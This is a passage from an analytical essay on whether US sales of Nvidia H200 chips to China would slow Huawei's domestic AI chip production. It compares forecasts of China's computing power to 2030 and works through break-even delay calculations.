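Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, used a similar comparison to study how Chinese developers responded to earlier American restrictions. They counted how often people "forked" (copied in order to modify) projects related to large language models on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They then compared Chinese and American activity around major US policy events.

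Forks (copies) of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for projects associated with the United States, a difference of about 131 forks a week across 1,000 projects. The gap was largest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced computing power. After the controls of October 2022, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

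The comparison with American projects accounts for worldwide enthusiasm for AI, but not for causes specific to China. For instance, Chinese labs released many popular open models in the same years, and Beijing was promoting open-source software. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the result as an association rather than proof that the controls caused the change.

Their findings make it more plausible that losing access to American technology leads Chinese developers to look for alternatives, as ByteDance did when it turned to Ascends. They don't measure how many chip sales Huawei gains. Copying a project is free and takes seconds, while moving to Ascends takes money and months of engineering, and Huawei has to find the parts to fill the order. Chip sales could therefore rise only a little even if the response in software is large.

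The study also measures what happened when Washington tightened its rules, whereas the H200 decision loosened them. Even if the H20 ban raised Huawei's sales considerably, lifting it might reverse only part of that gain, because some companies have already paid to move their software to Ascend chips.

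## How each argument changes projections of Chinese computing power to 2030

The sales record can't show how much Nvidia's chips hold Huawei back, but we can calculate how much delay to China's own production would cancel the computing power it gains by 2030 from importing a given number of H200s. If Chinese production grows as fast as the most optimistic forecast, that delay is only months or days. If production grows slowly, no delay before 2030 could cancel the gain from a very large sale.

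### Adding up China's chips

China's stock of AI computing power changes each year like this:

stock at year-end = stock a year earlier + domestic output + imports − retired chips

Nvidia's sales add to imports, but they may also displace some domestic output in the same year and delay its growth in later years.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates China's starting stock at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It adds up every source of chips, counting 0.46 million from legal imports, 0.45 million from smuggling, 0.90 million from Chinese factories and 1.03 million from rented foreign data centres. A companion article started from the computing power that Chinese AI companies seem to need and reached almost the same total. Its author concedes that both estimates could be wrong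 in ways that happen to match.

Without the rented chips, which aren't in China, the total is about 1.8 million. The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, and assumes these are about a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. Using the 660,000 estimate raises the stock inside China to about 2 million.

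The model's results also depend on how long chips last. If they last five years, the 0.2 million H100-equivalents that China bought before 2024 will be out of use by the end of 2028, and the whole starting stock of 2 million by the end of 2030. The 2030 total will then include only chips that China makes or imports from 2026 onwards, so the uncertainty in the starting figure will not affect it.

### Forecasts of Chinese output

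Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, counting only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei's output of such chips is about 0.12 million in 2026, so it would grow roughly eightfold in two years. Epoch AI's 2026 forecast of 0.88 million also includes chips with foreign or slower memory, so comparing it with the 2028 figure understates growth.

The 2028 estimate starts from Wang and colleagues' forecast that CXMT will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds 10 percent for XMC, a smaller memory maker, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it.

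Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher, at 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents. It assumes that Chinese memory makers will be starting 2 million wafers a month by the end of that year and using 30 percent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI assumes the 980 will be eight times as fast as the 950 because Huawei plans to double performance with each generation. Huawei would then make 3 to 4.5 million 980s, each equal to about four H100s.

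Epoch AI calls this one scenario rather than a prediction. Some estimates put China's 2030 memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million if nothing else changed.

Logic dies could also become scarce. Morgan Stanley expects China to have 50,000 advanced logic wafers a month by 2030, with a yield of about 50 percent, according to Index.vn. At 143 Ascend 950 dies per wafer, China would make about 43 million working dies a year. Even if Huawei got all of them, they would supply only about 11 million H100-equivalents at the 950's speed. To reach 12 to 18 million, Huawei would need more wafers or much better dies. More wafers are possible, since Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have 80,000 a month in 2027.

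Banks and brokerages forecast in dollars, so the table converts their figures to H100-equivalents, using a price of about $13,600 per H100-equivalent. That price is Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026, $12 billion, divided by Epoch AI's estimate of the company's output.

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 2027 | 2 million Ascend 950s | 1.0 million |
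| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million Ascend 950s | 2.0 million |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | about 1 million |
| Bernstein | 2028 | $91 billion of Chinese AI chips | 6.7 million |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | Huawei, with optimistic memory growth | 12–18 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 2030 | 76 percent of a $51 billion market | 2.8 million |

The converted figures are probably too low, because computing power tends to get cheaper. If the price halved by 2030, Morgan Stanley's forecast would imply 5.7 million. Tom's Hardware also reports a larger Morgan Stanley estimate of $67 billion for the 2030 market. So 4 million is a reasonable figure for a slow expansion.

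Bernstein's forecast for 2028, reported by Aigazine, is the hardest to reconcile with Epoch AI's. It covers all Chinese chipmakers, but Epoch AI attributes about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing power to Huawei, so the others can't account for most of the gap. Bernstein also expects Chinese supply to exceed demand that year, with $91 billion of supply and $88 billion of demand. If that happens, almost any H200 still in use would leave a Chinese chip unsold. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will still be short of memory in 2028 and could probably lose some orders without making fewer chips.

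### How many H200s to put in the model

In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia exports 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, or 7.5 million H100-equivalents in total. McGuire estimates that these exports would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 3 percent in 2027. McGuire meant the scenario to be moderate, since Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls.

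The first half of the scenario is already out of date. Nvidia's revenue can account for only about 120,000 H200s in 2026, and American rules wouldn't allow millions. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculates that the cap of half of American shipments would permit between 787,000 and 1 million H200s. The 7.5 million is therefore a test of what a much looser policy would do. The chips could arrive in 2027 and 2028 instead without changing the year-end totals for 2028 or 2030.

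IFP had earlier estimated what unlimited sales would do to the American lead. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares the computing power that each country would obtain from chips made in 2026. With no sales and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much as China. With unlimited H200 sales, its lead would shrink to between 1.3 and 4 times if American companies used 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times if they made full use of the faster 4-bit format on Nvidia's newer chips. (The summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.)

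IFP tested nine scenarios. It started from the amount Chinese buyers might spend on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, then cut the computing power they would get by 30 percent because H200 clusters are less cost-effective for training. It also allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and some continued smuggling. With a US lead of 1.3 times, China would get 43 percent of the two countries' combined total, so the scenarios with the smallest leads involve a very large volume of sales.

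IFP assumes, in line with the interim-compute argument, that these imports would add to Chinese production rather than replace it. A single-year comparison also leaves out any later damage to Huawei, so it can't test the undercutting argument.

### How long a delay would cancel the imports

Neither Epoch AI nor McGuire makes the following calculation, which combines the former's production forecasts with the latter's exports. Suppose the sales don't affect Chinese output through 2028 but then delay its growth by a year. China would make in 2029 what it would otherwise have made in 2028, and in 2030 what it would otherwise have made in 2029. The 2029 level appears in both versions and cancels out:

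loss by 2030 from a one-year delay = output in 2030 − output in 2028

With 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and 12 to 18 million in 2030, the loss is 11 to 17 million. A shorter delay costs proportionally less if output rises evenly between one year's level and the next, so:

break-even delay in years = imports ÷ (output in 2030 − output in 2028)

| H200s imported | Break-even delay if 2030 output is 12 million | If it is 18 million |
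|---|---|---|
| 7.5 million (McGuire's scenario) | 8 months | 5 months |
| 1 million (the most US rules allow, according to IFP) | 33 days | 21 days |
| 400,000 (about what Beijing conditionally cleared in January 2026) | 13 days | 9 days |
| 120,000 (what Nvidia's revenue can account for) | 4 days | 3 days |

These delays are short because Epoch AI's 2030 scenario has production growing extremely fast. If Huawei makes only 4 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a one-year delay would reduce China's total by 3 million, so it would take a delay of about seven weeks to offset imports of 400,000. Offsetting imports of 7.5 million would take a delay of two and a half years by the same formula, but only two years remain between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Even if output stayed at 1 million in 2029 and 2030, instead of rising to 2 million and then 4 million, China would lose only 4 million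 and would still be well ahead in 2030 because of the imports.

Nvidia warns that Huawei's production will soar, and the faster it would grow, the more computing power China would lose from a short delay. McGuire argues that Huawei can't make many chips, so the sales could delay little domestic production. Their disagreement about whether to sell H200s therefore comes partly from different forecasts of Huawei's growth, and they could agree on how much the sales slow Huawei while still disagreeing about the policy.

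Two adjustments shorten the break-even delay. The first is to assume that the H200s also displace some Ascends in the years when they arrive, which reduces China's initial gain. At a displacement rate of 0.2, the 7.5 million H200s add only 6 million, and a delay of about four to six and a half months would cancel that gain. The second is to assume that H200s last four years instead of five. The 3 million from 2026 would then be gone by the end of 2030, and a delay of three to five months would cancel the other 4.5 million.

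Nobody knows how much delay a given number of H200s would cause. A delay of several months seems plausible if China imported 7.5 million without protecting Huawei, because that is more than twice what Huawei would make from 2026 through 2028. SMIC and CXMT would have to commit to factories for 2029 and 2030 during those years, when buyers had plenty of Nvidia chips.

If imports total 400,000 H100-equivalents, the case for a delay is weaker, because Huawei probably has a backlog and CXMT profits from ordinary memory. But the break-even delay would then be too short for researchers to detect, because Epoch AI's range for Huawei's output in 2030 spans 6 million H100-equivalents, 15 times the imports.

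### Four possible totals for 2028 and 2030

The next table adds up the stock for four cases. In the first, Nvidia sells nothing and Huawei makes 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 0.9 million in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. Output then rises to 4 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030 if the ramp is fast, or to 2 million and then 4 million if it is slow. The figures for 2027 and 2029 are assumptions that fill gaps between forecasts.

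The other three cases add 7.5 million H200s by the end of 2028. In the undercutting case, Huawei loses half its output through 2028, a displacement rate of just under 0.2, and its growth after that is delayed by a year. In the interim-compute case, Beijing protects Huawei completely, so it loses no output. In the last case, the imports raise demand for AI services and therefore for domestic chips. Huawei makes 10 percent more chips in 2029 and 2030, but no more before then because it lacks the memory.

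| Case (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2028 | End of 2030, fast ramp | End of 2030, slow ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Nvidia sales | 4.6 | 21.8 | 8.8 |
| Undercutting | 10.7 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Interim compute, protected demand | 12.1 | 29.3 | 16.3 |
| Sales speed up the ramp | 12.1 | 31.2 | 16.9 |

The totals leave out smuggling after 2025, rented chips and smaller Chinese chipmakers. Including them would raise the total in every row. If the smaller chipmakers kept their current share, they would add about a quarter to domestic output.

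In every case with sales, China's computing power in 2028 is more than double what it would be without them. In the undercutting case, China has 7.9 million less by 2030 than it would without sales if Huawei's production ramps up quickly, but 3.1 million more if it ramps up slowly. In both versions, sales halve Huawei's early output and delay its production by a year. Whether that loss outweighs the imports depends on how much Huawei would have made without the sales.

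The 2030 total therefore depends most on how fast domestic output grows. With no Nvidia sales, moving from the slow ramp to the fast one adds 13 million H100-equivalents. A one-year delay subtracts 14 million on the fast ramp and 3 million on the slow one. The same-year displacement rate, which gets much of the attention in Washington, matters far less. In the model, Huawei makes only 2.8 million H100-equivalents from 2026 through 2028, so even if the H200s displaced every Ascend in those years, China would lose less than it would gain from the imports. For the undercutting argument to hold, the sales must also cause a lasting delay in investment.

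The results also depend on whether chips are compared by processing power or by memory bandwidth, which matters more for much of inference. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM to equal 2.8 million H100s in bandwidth in 2028, almost three times the figure for processing power. Imported H200s would also count for more, since each has about 40 percent more bandwidth than an H100, but their increase would be smaller. By 2028 the H200s would therefore make up a smaller share of China's inference capacity than the table implies.

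Events so far most closely match the first row. The H200s that Nvidia has probably sold to China would raise the 2028 total only from 4.6 million to 4.7 million, assuming all of them are used on the mainland. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market this year.

### Why computing power now may be worth more than computing power later

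The table compares computing power at the end of 2030, so it gives a chip added in 2026 the same weight as one added in 2030, even though the earlier chip will have done four more years of work. In the undercutting case with a fast ramp, China has more computing power at the end of every year through 2029 than it would have had without sales, and less only in 2030. If the H200s arrive on McGuire's schedule, the year-end differences add up to about 10 million more H100-equivalent-years of computing for China from 2026 through 2030.

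A chip also becomes a smaller share of the world's AI computing power as production grows. The world's stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's share has been shrinking, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the total at the end of that year, not counting smuggled chips. If computing power matters because companies and countries compete, a million H200s in 2026 could do more for China than several million in 2030.

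One rough way to adjust for this is to express China's gains and losses as shares of Nvidia's output in the same year. Epoch AI expects that output to roughly double each year, from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. McGuire's 3 million H200s would equal 13 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, and the next 4.5 million about 9 percent in 2027. On the fast ramp, China would lose 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029 and 11 million in 2030 from a one-year delay. Those losses would equal 3 percent and 11 percent of Nvidia's output if it stopped growing after 2028, or about 1.5 and 3 percent if it kept doubling. By this measure, China would gain more from the imports than it would lose from a one-year delay, at least until 2030.

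Getting computing power early may also help a company acquire more later. Phillips-Robins argues that more chips lead to better AI products, which bring in revenue that companies can spend on research. Much of the benefit comes from experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for research rather than for training or running the models it released. In McGuire's scenario, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would each get 750,000 H200s in the first year. With that many, any of them could build a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote in December 2025.

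Several considerations weigh against discounting later production heavily. A factory that makes 15 million H100-equivalents in 2030 can make at least as many in 2031, while imports end if either the US or Chinese government blocks them. If output keeps growing after 2030, a one-year delay means a larger loss of computing power each year, so a sale that gives China more computing power until 2030 could still leave it with less in 2032 than it would have had without the sale. Computing power could also matter most around 2030, if AI can do much more valuable work by then. H200s that sit in a Hong Kong warehouse for a year also lose much of the advantage of arriving early.

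AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that Washington decide how many chips to sell based on the two countries' relative computing power. Under such a policy, a fixed number of H200s would become less worrying every year as American computing power grew. But the sales would also do less to win Chinese customers as Huawei's chips improved, so waiting is not always safer.

### What hardly changes

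Nvidia's annual output far exceeds China's computing power in every row of the table. The largest Chinese total for the end of 2028, 12.1 million H100-equivalents, equals about six weeks of Nvidia's production that year. The largest total for 2030, 31.2 million, is less than a third of what Nvidia would make in a year if its output stayed at the 2028 level. The gap between China and the United States is even wider, because Nvidia makes only 63 percent of American AI computing power, according to IFP.

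Very large sales would narrow the gap much more in the short run. Nvidia makes about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If China had imported 3 million H200s, Nvidia's output for everyone else would have been only about five times China's total from Huawei and Nvidia combined. Critics of the sales usually have this kind of change in mind. The effect fades by 2030 unless the sales continue and grow, because by then Nvidia and China both produce much more computing power.

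More Chinese memory wouldn't close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia either. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese factories, and that this lead will shrink to 11 times by 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in processing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Nvidia's lead in total processing power over what Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM therefore falls only from about 200 times to 100 times. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would produce about 11 percent as much processing power as Nvidia.

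The sales could also reduce the computing power available to Nvidia's other customers. IFP estimates that while HBM is scarce, making 100,000 H200s for China uses memory that could have gone into 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together would have 1.7 times as much processing power as the H200s. Selling existing stock doesn't involve this trade-off, and by IFP's count Nvidia had as many as 950,000 H200s in March 2026. But if Nvidia had to manufacture 7.5 million H200s while HBM was scarce, it would give up nearly 13 million H100-equivalents of newer chips. That is more than half its output for 2026, or about an eighth of what Epoch AI expects it to make in 2028.
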